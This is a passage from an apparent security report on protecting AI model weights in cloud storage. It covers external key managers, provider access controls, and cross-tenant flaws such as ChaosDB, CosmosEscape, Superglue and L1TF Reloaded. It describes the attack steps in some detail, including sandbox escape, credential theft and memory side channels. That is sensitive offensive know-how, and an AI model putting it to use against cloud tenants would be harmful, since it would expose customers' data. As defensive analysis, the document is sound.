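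FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and its Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering. The Level 3 rating covers the device that holds the key, but not the storage service that receives the decrypted data key.

AWS's *Key stores* describes all of its options as equally secure, differing only in operational trade-offs. That holds if the customer already trusts AWS to keep its staff away from the keys and to process only legitimate requests. For a developer who is unsure whether AWS deserves that trust, keeping the key outside AWS makes a real but limited difference to security.

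### Delays and outages

An external key manager has to respond quickly. When AWS launched its version in 2022, it warned that KMS could not operate if responses typically took longer than 250 milliseconds. AWS now recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. Google Cloud times out requests after 150 milliseconds, according to its *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager*. In practice, the key manager must be fairly close to the data centre that uses it.

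An external key manager also has to handle bursts of requests. AWS's *Monitor external key stores* recommends capacity for 1,800 requests per second. One server loading the example checkpoint's 1,000 shards would make 1,000 requests, which would take less than a second at that rate. If 100 servers started at once, their 100,000 requests would occupy the key manager for nearly a minute. AWS tells customers not to use external keys or CloudHSM keys for high-volume S3 work. These systems handle a few thousand large files better than millions of small ones, but a big cluster restarting after a failure could still overload them.

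If the external key manager fails, a model already in memory can keep running, but new servers can't load the weights. A training job can't save a new checkpoint or reload an old one after a crash. On AWS, customers also can't start virtual machines whose disks depend on the key. One of the product's own managers described the arrangement as relying on "a very fragile path" for something essential.

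Google Cloud advises customers to run at least two replicas of the key manager, each with three or more machines, and to keep backup copies of the keys in several places. Neither Google Cloud nor AWS can recover the data if the external key is lost, so a developer that lost the key to its only copy of a finished model might have to pay to train it again. AWS now does not recommend external key stores except for customers who must keep keys outside AWS. It suggests using imported keys that expire quickly instead, which it says might give similar control without the availability risk.

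### What the providers say about their staff

AWS states publicly that no mechanism exists for anyone, including its own operators, to view, access or export an unencrypted master key, even during disaster recovery. It says that any administrative action on the HSMs requires several employees, and that an independent group within Amazon and an outside laboratory review the controls on changes to the HSMs' firmware.

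In *Data protection strategies for the cloud*, a slide deck for an AWS event, KMS product manager Jeremy Stieglitz (2022) wrote that staff cannot log in to an HSM while it holds keys and must wipe the device before changing its software. He also quoted a control from AWS's SOC 1 report, an outside auditor's examination of the company's internal controls. Under that control, "no single AWS employee" can gain access to the key material. This is narrower than the public statement because it doesn't rule out access by several employees working together.

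Outside auditors also assess KMS under ISO 27001, the payment-card industry's rules and the US government's FedRAMP programme, and customers can get the documents from AWS. These assessments are better evidence than a promise alone, but auditors check only whether particular controls exist and worked when they looked. They can't rule out that someone could get around those controls.

Microsoft likewise says it designed Azure Key Vault, its main key service, so that Microsoft does not see or extract customers' keys. Google Cloud offers HSMs validated to Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. It is also unusually open about when its staff may use a customer's key without extracting it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* lists backups, support requests, repairs, abuse investigations and checks during suspected outages.

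To protect encrypted weights, controlling who can use the master key matters more than preventing its extraction, because a thief who can get the key service to unwrap 1,000 data keys doesn't need the master key itself. AWS says that nobody can use a customer's key without the customer's permission, but KMS relies on other systems to identify the requester. An intruder who can pose as an authorised user, for example with a stolen signing key for login tokens, can have the shards decrypted even if every HSM works as certified.

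### Google's Key Access Justifications

Google Cloud addresses the problem of staff use by attaching a reason code to each request for a key. This feature, Key Access Justifications, is available only with its Assured Workloads packages, and it lets the customer set a policy that allows or refuses requests according to their codes. Google enforces the policy for keys in its own service. With some external key managers from Fortanix and Thales, the customer can have the external system enforce it instead.

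The effect of refusing a request to use the key depends on the request's justification code. Refusing the customer's own requests, or the routine operations of Google's automated systems, makes the service unavailable, according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*. Refusing support requests limits what Google's staff can do about a fault, though Google says support tickets rarely require this access. Refusing access for troubleshooting makes the service less reliable and makes it harder for Google to recover from outages. Legal demands and Google's own security reviews have separate codes, so a customer can refuse those and still run its model.

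Some of the codes in Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* could alert a developer to a takeover. They mark requests that look normal but come after either a Google administrator reset the organisation's most powerful account within the previous seven days or an emergency access operation involved a resource in the same project. A developer could refuse such requests for its weights, but this might stop its own work until the seven days have passed.

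Google's systems may also send a general code when a technical fault prevents them from producing a precise reason. This code covers the customer's own access, automated operations and some support access by Google staff. Google recommends allowing it to avoid outages, since a developer that refuses it may find its model offline because of a fault at Google. But allowing it may also admit staff access that the developer meant to refuse.

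In every case, Google's systems supply the reason for the access, and the customer can't independently check it, though Google has committed to protecting the integrity of the reason codes. Google's log records the reason only after the operation has finished, so a developer can use it to investigate an access but not to prevent it.

### Testing the claim that an external key shuts the provider out

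An older post, Google Cloud's *Key Access Justifications*, says that when customers combine these controls with an external key, Google cannot decrypt stored data without their approval. The design supports this claim for data at rest, provided Google's software works as described. The claim does not cover data that Google's machines are using. According to Google's own overview, the justifications govern only the step from stored data to data in use.

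On AWS, KMS generates the data key, so the provider has the plain key before the external manager adds its layer of wrapping. AWS then gives the plain key to S3 to encrypt the shard, and S3 receives it again whenever someone reads the shard. AWS says its services erase the key. If altered or faulty software kept a copy, that copy could still decrypt the shard after the external manager was disconnected.

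A virtual machine can keep reading from and writing to an attached encrypted disk after the customer disables the master key, as AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains. While the disk is attached, AWS keeps its unencrypted data key in the server's Nitro hardware, the company's own cards for storage and networking. AWS removes the data key only after someone detaches the disk, and the next attempt to attach it fails.

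The developer can further limit the provider's access by encrypting the shards before upload and wrapping the data keys on its own equipment, so that S3 and KMS never have access to the data keys. The serving machine still needs those keys, however, and on ordinary hardware, provider staff who can run code on the host can read the weights in its memory. This is true under all four arrangements, whatever the key settings. Preventing it requires a trusted execution environment and a key service that releases keys only to machines that can prove which software they have started.

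An external key still gives the developer a record that the provider's staff can't erase. Each request from AWS includes the identity that asked for decryption, and the developer's proxy can apply its own rules before passing the request on. If a model server normally unwraps 1,000 keys when it starts and none afterwards, a second burst at night would be suspicious, and the developer could automatically refuse further requests and call an engineer. But the developer has to trust AWS to report that identity truthfully, and a thief using a real server's identity at a plausible time might look like an ordinary restart.

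The refusal must also come quickly. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a quarter of the shards, which may be enough for some models, in less than seven minutes. If the thief requests all 1,000 shards at once, S3 can obtain all the data keys within seconds and continue sending the files after the developer has cut off the external key. The proxy should therefore limit how fast it unwraps keys, although a low limit would also slow legitimate restarts.

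### Stored copies, backups and discarded disks

Defenders of external keys can reply that most copies of a developer's weights are not running anywhere. A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and a company may also keep abandoned experiments, older models and backups. The data key for each copy stays wrapped until the copy is needed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the confidentiality of weights. Encryption under a separate, well-guarded key protects these stored copies, which the two companies' design for protecting a running model does not cover.

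Provider-managed encryption also offers much of this protection, including for discarded disks. The external key adds protection against someone who controls the provider's storage and key services, or who uses a court order to demand stored files from the provider. They cannot decrypt the files unless the developer's key manager approves the request or a usable data key remains somewhere.

The developer can also make old copies permanently unreadable by destroying the external key. This works even on backups that the developer has forgotten about or can't delete, provided they are encrypted under the same key. It doesn't affect weights that somebody has already copied unencrypted. Because the provider's machines handled unencrypted weights when the model was trained, an external key protects an archive against later break-ins but can't undo a break-in that happened during training.

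These benefits are greatest if old checkpoints have a different master key from the model in daily use, because the developer can then cut off access to the archive without stopping its public service. It could keep that access off for months and require two people to approve restoring it, so that an intruder who took over the cloud account in the meantime would find only encrypted files in the archive.

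## Two takeovers of Azure Cosmos DB: ChaosDB in 2021 and CosmosEscape in 2025

Network rules, permissions and encryption keys all depend on the provider's managed services keeping customers separate. Researchers at the security company Wiz twice found ways to break that separation in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's main cloud database. The first set of flaws, which they named ChaosDB, and the second, CosmosEscape, could each have let one Azure customer read and change other customers' databases. Only CosmosEscape is known to have also bypassed the private endpoints and network rules of customers who had closed their databases to outsiders.

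### Cosmos DB and its keys

Cosmos DB, which Microsoft launched in 2017, stores application records and can spread them over many regions. Companies use it for chatbots, web applications and the recommendation systems of online shops, according to *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Microsoft also uses it in its own products, including Teams and Copilot. Each customer keeps its databases in one or more accounts, and Microsoft runs the underlying machines.

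Every account has a primary key, a secret that programs use to get access to the account. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* compares it to the root password of a traditional database, because anyone who has it can read, change or delete everything in the account. A secondary key gives the same access, so that the customer can switch its programs to one key while replacing the other. Two more keys allow only reading. All four keys stay valid until the customer regenerates them.

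By default, an account accepts any request from the internet that carries valid credentials, according to Microsoft's *Configure IP firewall for Azure Cosmos DB*. Unless the customer had changed that setting, a thief needed only the primary key.

### How ChaosDB worked

In 2019, Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook to Cosmos DB, a tool for writing and running short programs in a web browser, which customers could use to explore and chart their data. Each notebook ran in a container, which keeps its software separate from the rest of the machine. Microsoft intended customers to run their own code there with only an ordinary user's rights, and Python code ran that way. But C# code ran with root privileges, meaning full administrative rights, because the component that ran it had them. The researchers used this to become administrators of their own container.

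The next boundary was a set of firewall rules that stopped the container from contacting certain internal addresses. Microsoft had put these rules inside the container, where a root user could delete them, and the researchers deleted them. Wiz later suggested enforcing such rules outside the container, where root privileges inside it would not have been enough to remove them.

One of the newly reachable addresses led to a service that returns information about the machine querying it. The notebook ran Linux, but the response described a Windows machine in a subscription the researchers did not own. They concluded that the response described the host, the shared machine on which their container ran.

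Another address led to WireServer, which gives every Azure virtual machine the settings for its management programs. WireServer also supplies the certificates and private keys needed to decrypt the secret parts of those settings. A private key lets a program prove that it is the service named on the matching certificate. WireServer did not check whether the request came from the host's own management program. The researchers expected one pair of keys but received 25 certificates with their private keys. The format was so obscure that they had to reverse-engineer Microsoft's Windows software to decode it.

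One of these certificates gave the researchers access to the local cluster of Service Fabric, Microsoft's system for running services across groups of machines. The cluster listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers', each with its encrypted primary key. Another of the 25 certificates decrypted those keys. The list also contained login tokens that would have let the researchers run code in customers' notebooks, and passwords for the storage that held saved notebooks.

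At this stage, an attacker still had to work from inside a notebook. But the researchers had also found the keys to some of Microsoft's internal storage accounts, which held hundreds of gigabytes of operational data. In the logs there, they found references to clusters with public addresses. They then scanned Microsoft's network and found more than 100 publicly reachable management endpoints for such clusters. They could log in to these over the internet with the certificate they had used on the local cluster, so an attacker who had copied the certificate could have kept access after Microsoft switched the notebooks off.

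According to Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021), the team used only 6 of the 25 secrets in less than a week of research. The team believed it could nearly have taken over the whole service, but stopped because it was uncomfortable exploring that much power.

### The response in August 2021

The researchers first got into other customers' accounts on 9 August 2021 and reported the flaws on 12 August. By 14 August, Microsoft had disabled the notebook feature for everyone, and on 16 August the researchers noticed that some of the credentials they had obtained no longer worked. Microsoft paid them a $40,000 bounty on 17 August and confirmed on 23 August that the flaws affected several thousand customers. Wiz's pages give two dates for the publication of its findings, 25 and 26 August.

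Disabling the notebooks did not invalidate primary keys that someone might already have copied. Only the customers could safely replace those keys, because regenerating a key cuts off every program still using the old one. Wiz's *ChaosDB* guide for affected customers recommends moving every program to the secondary key, regenerating the primary key, and then moving the programs to the new primary key.

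Microsoft said its investigation found no access to customer data through the flaws by third parties or the researchers. It compared the researchers' report with its internal logs, then searched for similar past activity. It notified customers who were actively using notebooks or had created an account between 7 and 13 August, roughly the period of the research. These made up over 30 per cent of all Cosmos DB customers.

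Wiz thought that many more customers had been exposed. According to its *ChaosDB* announcement, new accounts had the notebook feature on by default from February 2021, but the feature switched itself off after three days if the customer did not use it. If an account was created in March 2021, an attacker could therefore have taken its key in the first three days and used it months later, even if the owner had never opened a notebook. Wiz's question-and-answer page, also titled *ChaosDB*, says that most Cosmos DB customers were probably exposed at some point, and that Wiz does not know whether anyone exploited the flaws in practice.

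The two companies' positions are compatible, because a key can be exposed without being stolen. Microsoft had the better evidence about theft, since it could search its own logs for the steps the researchers had described. However, it did not say in its statement how far back it had searched. Customers could check their logs for unusual addresses only if they had already turned on logging.

### Whether a closed network protected customers from ChaosDB

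ChaosDB let an attacker steal an account's primary key whatever the account's network settings were. The settings mattered only when the attacker tried to use the key from their own machine. Microsoft's notice to customers similarly said that accounts with a firewall or virtual network rules had additional protection. Some reports in 2021 said that ChaosDB affected only accounts that accepted connections from external addresses. That claim comes from Wiz's guide for customers, which heavily qualifies it further down.

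Many of those firewalls let other tenants in. Some Azure services have no fixed address, so customers who needed them often chose an option that accepts connections from all Azure data centres. Microsoft warns that this option also admits requests from other customers' subscriptions, so an attacker could rent a virtual machine on Azure and use the stolen key from there. Wiz said that most Cosmos DB accounts had such an exception. It also said that the only practical way to exclude other tenants completely was to accept connections through private endpoints alone, which stopped many Azure services from working with the database.

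The reports were therefore right only about the minority of accounts that really were closed to other tenants, and only about an attacker who used the stolen key in the ordinary way. What an attacker with all of the researchers' access could have done is less clear. Each notebook came with its account's credentials already installed, and the researchers could have run code in other customers' notebooks. If a firewalled account accepted connections from its own notebook, an attacker could have bypassed the firewall by running code there, though Wiz does not report trying this.

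In its later account of the research, Wiz said that customers had had no defence. This contradicts its own guide, which says that accounts without notebooks were unaffected and recommends strict network limits. But the claim is fair for customers who kept the default settings, many of whom did not know that their accounts came with a notebook.

In 2022, the security company Orca found a separate flaw, called CosMiss, in the same feature. Anyone who knew the identifier of a notebook's workspace could take full control of the notebook without logging in, according to SiliconANGLE's *Azure Cosmos DB vulnerability gave access without authentication* (2022).

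### How CosmosEscape worked

Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes an attack that began with database queries, which any customer may send to their own account, and needed no notebook. The queries used Gremlin, a language for data about connections, such as which users are friends.

Most open-source Gremlin software runs on Java, but an error message from Cosmos DB mentioned .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, so the researchers guessed that Microsoft had written a custom engine. Gremlin engines often turn each query into a small program and run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop the program from doing anything but answer the query. Microsoft's sandbox did not sufficiently restrict reflection, a .NET feature that lets a running program find and call other code. The researchers used queries to their own database to read and write files on the server, and then to run code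 of their choice.

The server was part of what Wiz calls the DB Gateway, a service that runs queries for many tenants on shared machines. The customers' databases were on other machines, and the gateway connected to each with the account's primary key, as an ordinary program would. It got that key by using a signing key, a secret that proved its requests were genuine.

The signing key, which Wiz called the Cosmos Master Key, worked for every account on the service, in all regions and for all the query languages the researchers list. It also worked through publicly accessible endpoints. In 2021, the researchers had copied encrypted primary keys from a cluster's list and decrypted them. With the master key, an attacker could instead request the current primary key of any account by name.

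The attacker could choose a target using the Config Store, a directory in each region that recorded every account's name, owner and network settings. The directory was itself a Cosmos DB database, so the master key opened it too. An attacker could search it for one organisation's tenant identifier and request only the keys to that organisation's databases. This would suit a state that wanted to steal from a single AI developer, since taking one customer's keys would leave fewer traces for Microsoft to notice than taking thousands of customers' keys.

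The Hacker News (2026) points out that the published attack starts from a Gremlin database that the attacker controls and has credentials for. Wiz has not said whether the attack required anything else. It also did not publish the query, and planned to present the full attack chain at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

### Network isolation enforced by the gateway

CosmosEscape also reached accounts that accepted only private connections. Customers who disabled public access and connected through a private endpoint still shared Cosmos DB's gateway with other tenants. The gateway decided whether to accept a request by reading the account's network restrictions from the Config Store.

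An attacker who controls the gateway does not have to pass that check. They can request the account's primary key and connect to the database from the gateway, as the gateway does when it answers a legitimate query. Wiz says this gave direct access to private databases. It adds that write access to the Config Store suggested an attacker could also have rewritten accounts' network settings, but it does not report changing another customer's settings.

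ChaosDB involved a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In 2021 the firewall rules were inside the container they were meant to restrain, and in 2025 the software that enforced network isolation was on a machine that ran customers' queries as code. In both cases, an attacker who escaped the limits on their own code could also get past the network rule.

Wiz recommends putting at least one strong boundary tightly around anything customers can run, and keeping privileged credentials and internal interfaces outside it. The same sandbox escape would have exposed far less if the gateway could have obtained keys only for the account whose query it was running. Private endpoints still blocked outsiders who had stolen a key but did not control the gateway.

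### Eight months to remove the master key

Wiz reported CosmosEscape on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft acknowledged the report the same day. By 22 November, Microsoft had blocked the Gremlin entry point. It finished removing the platform-wide key in July 2026, and Wiz published its findings on 30 July.

The master key therefore remained in use for about eight months after Microsoft learned of the problem. During that time, anyone who found another way to run code on the gateway might have been able to obtain it. Microsoft said it had searched for similar routes through extensive penetration testing (simulated attacks) and found none.

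Practitioners quoted in InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) disagreed about the delay. Some thought Microsoft had been slow. Others replied that the gateway had used the master key to fetch an account's key before forwarding its requests, so removing the master key meant rebuilding the credential checks for a database used by tens of thousands of customers and by Microsoft itself. This seems a good reason for the delay, but until the end of July customers had no public warning to help them decide whether to move sensitive data elsewhere.

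Microsoft told Wiz that it had reviewed access logs extensively and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. It said that no customer data had been accessed and that customers did not need to do anything. InfoQ notes that Microsoft published no security advisory of its own, although it had for ChaosDB and CosMiss, and that the flaw has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Neither company has said when the vulnerable engine went into service or what period the log review covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review covered the whole time the flaw existed. If the flaw had existed for years and the logs covered only some months, Microsoft's finding would be much weaker.

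Independent researchers also considered the flaw serious. Vaisha Bernard of the Dutch security firm Eye Security told Reuters that hackers could have caused "pretty serious damage" if they had found it first. Karl Fosaaen of NetSPI, an American security firm, said Cosmos DB often contained sensitive data, but cautioned that researchers find flaws like this in cloud services from time to time. Microsoft did not say how many customers could have been affected.

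### Wiz's owner and its AI tool

Google, a competitor of Microsoft, completed its purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, after Wiz reported the flaw to Microsoft but before it published its findings (Google, 2026). The companies had announced the deal a year earlier. Wiz also sells cloud security products, so it had commercial reasons to publicise the flaw even before the sale.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw, thanked Wiz and changed its systems, so these interests are not a good reason to doubt that the flaw existed. The interests matter more for the claims about scale. Microsoft did not say in its statement whether the master key opened every database on the service, including Microsoft's own, so the evidence for that claim comes mainly from Wiz.

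The researchers had help from an early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Wiz's *Atlas* reports that the system works autonomously and confirms each finding by building a working attack. The company says Atlas succeeded on 90.9 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a public benchmark for AI vulnerability research, and found more than 200 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software.

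Those results concern public source code, but Cosmos DB's engine is proprietary to Microsoft. Wiz does not say what Atlas contributed to the CosmosEscape research. Atlas might have suggested the attack on the sandbox, or only analysed files the researchers already had. CosmosEscape is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could take over a cloud service without expert help.

However, even limited help from AI could raise the risk to customers. Anyone who opens an account can send queries to a cloud database, so its safety has depended partly on how few people have the skill and patience to escape its sandbox. If AI systems make that work easier, more people will try, and some will not disclose the flaws they find. Bernard told Reuters that researchers had recently been finding many severe flaws at cloud providers, though Reuters does not report that he connected this with AI.

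### Which customer settings would have helped

| Customer setting | ChaosDB | CosmosEscape |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook feature off | Yes, according to Wiz, but it was on by default in new accounts | No, the attack did not use notebooks |
| Firewall limiting which addresses can connect | Blocked use of a stolen key from elsewhere, unless the customer had admitted all Azure data centres | No, the gateway enforced the limits |
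| Private endpoints only | Blocked use of a stolen key from outside the customer's network | No, for the same reason |
| Regenerating keys | Made a copied key useless | No, the master key could fetch the new one |
| Disabling account keys altogether | Should have made a stolen key useless | Not disclosed |
| Encrypting records before storing them | Kept them unreadable if the decryption key was elsewhere | The same |

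Regenerating a key helps only if the attacker can't steal the new one too. In 2021, this depended on Microsoft closing the notebook route and revoking the stolen certificates, because someone who could still log in to the clusters might have been able to read a new key as easily as the old one. Regular rotation, which Microsoft recommends, would have shortened the time a copied key worked, but it would have given no protection against the master key.

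Customers can also replace the account keys with role-based access control, under which each person or program logs in with its own identity and permissions. *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) from CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, noted that customers who used this with Cosmos DB's SQL interface could disable the primary and secondary keys. Doing so should have made a primary key stolen through ChaosDB useless.

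Whether this would have stopped CosmosEscape is uncertain. Because the gateway used primary keys to reach the databases, an account with its keys disabled might have refused the connection. But the gateway also had to answer legitimate queries to such accounts, so it must have had another way to reach them, and Wiz does not say whether an attacker could have used it.

Of the measures in the table, only encryption before upload would have kept data confidential in both cases, provided the decryption keys were not also in Cosmos DB. An attacker could still have deleted or replaced the encrypted records. Few customers would encrypt everything this way, because a database cannot easily search or sort encrypted data.

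### Whether either flaw could have exposed weights

Neither flaw is known to have exposed any model's weights. Developers normally keep checkpoints in object storage, while Cosmos DB is built for large numbers of small records. AI companies do use Cosmos DB. Microsoft (2026) names OpenAI in its account of a conference on the database, but does not connect the database to weights. An attacker who used either flaw against an AI developer would more probably have obtained conversations, customer records or records of internal systems than weights.

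Those records could still help someone reach the weights. An engineer might have saved a password for the checkpoint's storage in one of them. Or a serving system might read from the database which model file to load and where to send its logs, and an attacker with write access could change either. A developer can prevent both problems by keeping credentials out of ordinary databases and by not letting a database outside the weight-holding segment control what happens inside that segment.

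A second indirect route is beyond the developer's control. Wiz says that Entra ID, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what, also stores data in Cosmos DB, and that its databases were potentially accessible. If these held the records that grant permissions, an attacker might have changed them to get access to a developer's storage, then downloaded the checkpoint as an authorised user. But nobody has demonstrated this route. Wiz does not report reaching the data, and it does not say what Entra ID keeps there or whether changing it would have had this effect.

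The closer parallel would be a similar flaw in object storage itself. Object stores also depend on the provider's software for network isolation. A developer can restrict its bucket to requests from one virtual network, but it has no machine of its own in front of the bucket to enforce that rule, so the provider's systems must check each request. It is less certain whether the machines that check requests also hold credentials for every tenant's files, as the Cosmos DB gateway in effect did. The providers may have separated these functions more carefully in their object stores.

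An object store also gives an attacker fewer chances to run code on the provider's machines, because its basic work is to save, list and return files. Both Cosmos DB attacks began in a feature that ran customers' code or turned their queries into programs. The accounts of ChaosDB and CosmosEscape do not mention a comparable takeover of an object store, but they were not surveys of such flaws, so this is little evidence that nobody has found one. An attacker could also reach the files through a flaw in a different managed service that has permission to read them, which is why a flaw in AWS Glue, Amazon's service for preparing data, matters for checkpoints.

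An attacker who controlled an object store's front end, as the researchers controlled the gateway, could probably get usable weights by copying the decrypted shards while the developer's servers loaded the model, even if the store used a customer-managed key. The copies would not pass through the segment's firewall or bandwidth limit. Encrypting the checkpoint before upload would still protect it, as long as the attacker could not reach the data keys.

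## Cross-tenant flaws at AWS and Google Cloud

Like Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud have had flaws that let one customer reach another's data. Researchers broke the separation between tenants at AWS through Glue, a data-preparation service, and at Google Cloud through a flaw in the processors of rented machines. The AWS attack could have let an intruder download a stored checkpoint at full speed. The Google Cloud attack copied about one byte per second from a running machine, which is far too slow for weights but fast enough for a password or key.

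### The AWS Glue flaw

AWS Glue collects, cleans and combines data from a customer's storage and databases. The customer defines programs, called jobs, that run on machines AWS operates. According to The Stack, the security company Orca Security discovered in September 2021 a way to take over the service, and published the flaw as Superglue on 13 January 2022.

AWS runs Glue from its own accounts. Orca found that it could exploit a Glue feature, which it did not name, to obtain credentials for a role in one of those accounts. A role on AWS is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily, and this one had full access to Glue's internal interface. A misconfiguration in that interface then let the researchers gain administrator privileges over all of Glue's resources in the region. They could read and change the records of other customers' jobs.

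They could also enter customers' own accounts. A customer who wants Glue to read files creates a role with permission to read them and allows Glue to assume it. Every account that uses Glue has at least one such role, and someone with the service's own credentials could assume these roles as Glue does.

Orca tested this only between its own accounts. AWS reproduced the flaw within hours, deployed a partial fix worldwide by the next morning, and completed the repair a few days later. In a statement carried by The Cyber Post, AWS said it had analysed logs going back to Glue's launch in 2017 and found that the only activity connected with the flaw was between the researchers' accounts. In its statement after ChaosDB, Microsoft did not say what period it had checked.

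AWS added that customers could see everything Glue did in their accounts in CloudTrail, its activity log. But customers could only partly check the company's conclusion this way, because CloudTrail does not record reads of individual S3 files unless the customer turns that on.

### Service roles as a route to a checkpoint

Suppose a developer uses Glue to prepare training text and lets its role read every bucket in the account to avoid listing the right ones. If one of those buckets held a checkpoint, an attacker in control of Glue could have assumed the role and downloaded the shards without passing through the developer's firewall. If the role could also use the master key, S3 would have decrypted the shards, giving the attacker usable weights.

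The developer could have prevented this by not giving any managed service a role that can read the checkpoint. AWS said the flaw could not have affected customers who did not use Glue. A developer that needs Glue for training data can keep the data and the checkpoints in separate accounts, and leave Glue's role out of both the storage policy and the key policy for the weights. Encrypting the checkpoint before upload would also have prevented it, as long as Glue's role could not unwrap the data keys.

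A rule that accepts requests only from the segment's own network is a less certain defence. It would have blocked an attacker using the role from a machine outside that network, unless the developer had made an exception for Glue. But an attacker who could rewrite a customer's job might have been able to make the job copy the files from inside an approved network, though Orca does not report trying this.

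AppSync, an AWS service for building data interfaces, had the same weakness as Glue. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes how its researchers used AppSync to take on roles that trusted it in other companies' accounts. A "confused deputy" is a program with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into using them. AWS fixed the flaw and said that nobody had used it against customers.

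A less privileged person inside the company can exploit the same kind of mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, its Cloud Build and Developer Connect services used to check only their own permissions before retrieving certain stored secrets for a user. They now check the user's permissions too. A developer that grants a service access to something needs to check who can give that service instructions.

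### How one virtual machine can read another's memory

Superglue depended on a service that the customer had chosen to use, but the attack on Google Cloud began in the physical server that different customers' virtual machines share. VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, named the attack L1TF Reloaded because it revives a processor flaw from 2018.

Processors save time by running some instructions before determining whether they are needed. If they are not, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched along the way stays for a while in a cache, a small and very fast memory. A program cannot read a secret byte directly from the discarded results, but it can make those instructions use the byte's value to choose which of 256 entries to fetch from the program's own table. The program then times how long each entry takes to load. The fastest is the one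 already in the cache, and its position in the table gives the value of the byte.

The 2018 flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), affects older Intel processors. The hypervisor normally controls how a virtual machine's memory addresses are translated, which confines the machine to its own share of memory. If the virtual machine marks an address as invalid, an affected processor skips this translation. It briefly treats the address as a location in the server's physical memory and uses whatever the core's innermost cache holds for that location. Providers responded by clearing this cache before a virtual machine resumes and by preventing two customers from using the same core at the same time.

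These defences left a gap, because a core usually runs two threads at once, and one may be running the hypervisor while the other runs the customer's program. The hypervisor rarely handles secrets at such moments, so Linux developers doubted that the gap mattered in practice. VUSec's researchers found a way to make it fetch them. They used hypervisor code that checks whether a number supplied by the customer is within the length of a list before looking up that entry. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will succeed. When the attacker then sends a number far beyond the end of the list, the processor fetches whatever is at that location before the check fails. This code pattern, known as half-Spectre, is very common, and developers had considered it nearly harmless because it doesn't pass the fetched data to the attacker, but L1TF lets the attacker read that data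 from the core's other thread.

### Stealing a web server's key on Google Cloud

Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe in *Rain* how they tested the attack on production machines at Google Cloud and AWS. They rented the machines through ordinary customer accounts, and neither company told them which software or defences the machines used. To avoid exposing anyone else's data, they rented whole servers and ran both the attacking and the victim virtual machines on them. Both providers confirmed that these servers use the same hardware and software as shared ones.

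The researchers targeted a web server's private key, which a thief could use to impersonate the website. They spent most of their effort finding the key in hundreds of gigabytes of memory. They started from the hypervisor's record of their own virtual machine and followed references to the victim's machine, then to the web server running inside it. The key consists of two large prime numbers. A single wrong digit would almost certainly have produced a number that wasn't prime, so the researchers could confirm that they had copied the key correctly by checking that both numbers were prime.

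On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts succeeded, taking 14.2 hours on average. About three-quarters of that time was spent finding the position of the list in physical memory, the first step, which could take from half an hour to three days. Copying the key took less than half an hour. The researchers then added virtual machines that kept the server's memory, disks and network busy. All ten further attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

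The attack achieved less on AWS. The researchers could read the hypervisor's data and see that other virtual machines were present, but they could not read those machines' contents. AWS's Nitro hypervisor normally keeps customers' memory out of the addresses it can use, so the attack could not make the hypervisor fetch that memory. Saidi wrote for AWS in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk.

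The researchers agreed that there was no direct risk, but they did not rule out a leak. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) eventually read AWS's internal record of a victim's virtual machine, which the hypervisor had kept in another part of its memory. They did not settle whether any of the victim's own memory could be reached in a similar way, and they urged Amazon to publish the details of its defence. When they wrote the later paper, AWS had still not told them exactly which memory it excludes.

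The researchers reported the attack to both companies in May 2025 and made it public in August. Linux adopted their fix for the faulty code, and AWS and Google deployed it. Google also introduced address space isolation on the affected machines, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time. This should protect better than the fix alone, because Google had tried in 2020 to remove every such code pattern from this part of the hypervisor and the researchers still found one they could use.

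### One byte per second

L1TF Reloaded would have been too slow to give an attacker usable weights directly. At one byte per second, the 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about 63,000 years to copy. The smallest useful copy considered earlier, 125 gigabytes, would take nearly 4,000 years, or about a century with forty attacking machines on the same server. These figures ignore errors, which were frequent on Google Cloud.

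It could have given them a credential. A serving machine that loads a checkpoint holds in memory a credential, perhaps 1,000 bytes long, that proves its identity. Copying it at the speed of the web server attack would take less than two hours. Such credentials expire, but an attacker who has finished the slow search can return to copy the replacement. The attacker could then use the credential to request the checkpoint from the storage service and receive it decrypted, unless the developer accepts requests only from its own network.

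If the developer had encrypted the shards before upload, the attacker would also need the 32 kilobytes of data keys. Copying them at one byte per second would take about nine hours if there were no errors, and the serving machine may erase each key soon after using it.

### Machines rented whole

The attack requires the attacker and the victim to be on the same physical server, so the simplest defence is to share the server with no other tenant. Large accelerator servers usually provide this without any special setting, because a developer who rents a server with eight GPUs as one virtual machine normally gets all its processors and memory.

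Smaller machines are more exposed. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that customers never use the same core at the same time, though some sizes of machine share the processor's outermost cache. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a customer renting half the server has a whole processor and shares no cache. Having a separate processor would probably not stop an attack like L1TF Reloaded if the hypervisor can address all of the server's memory, because the attacker makes the hypervisor bring the victim's data to the attacker's own core.

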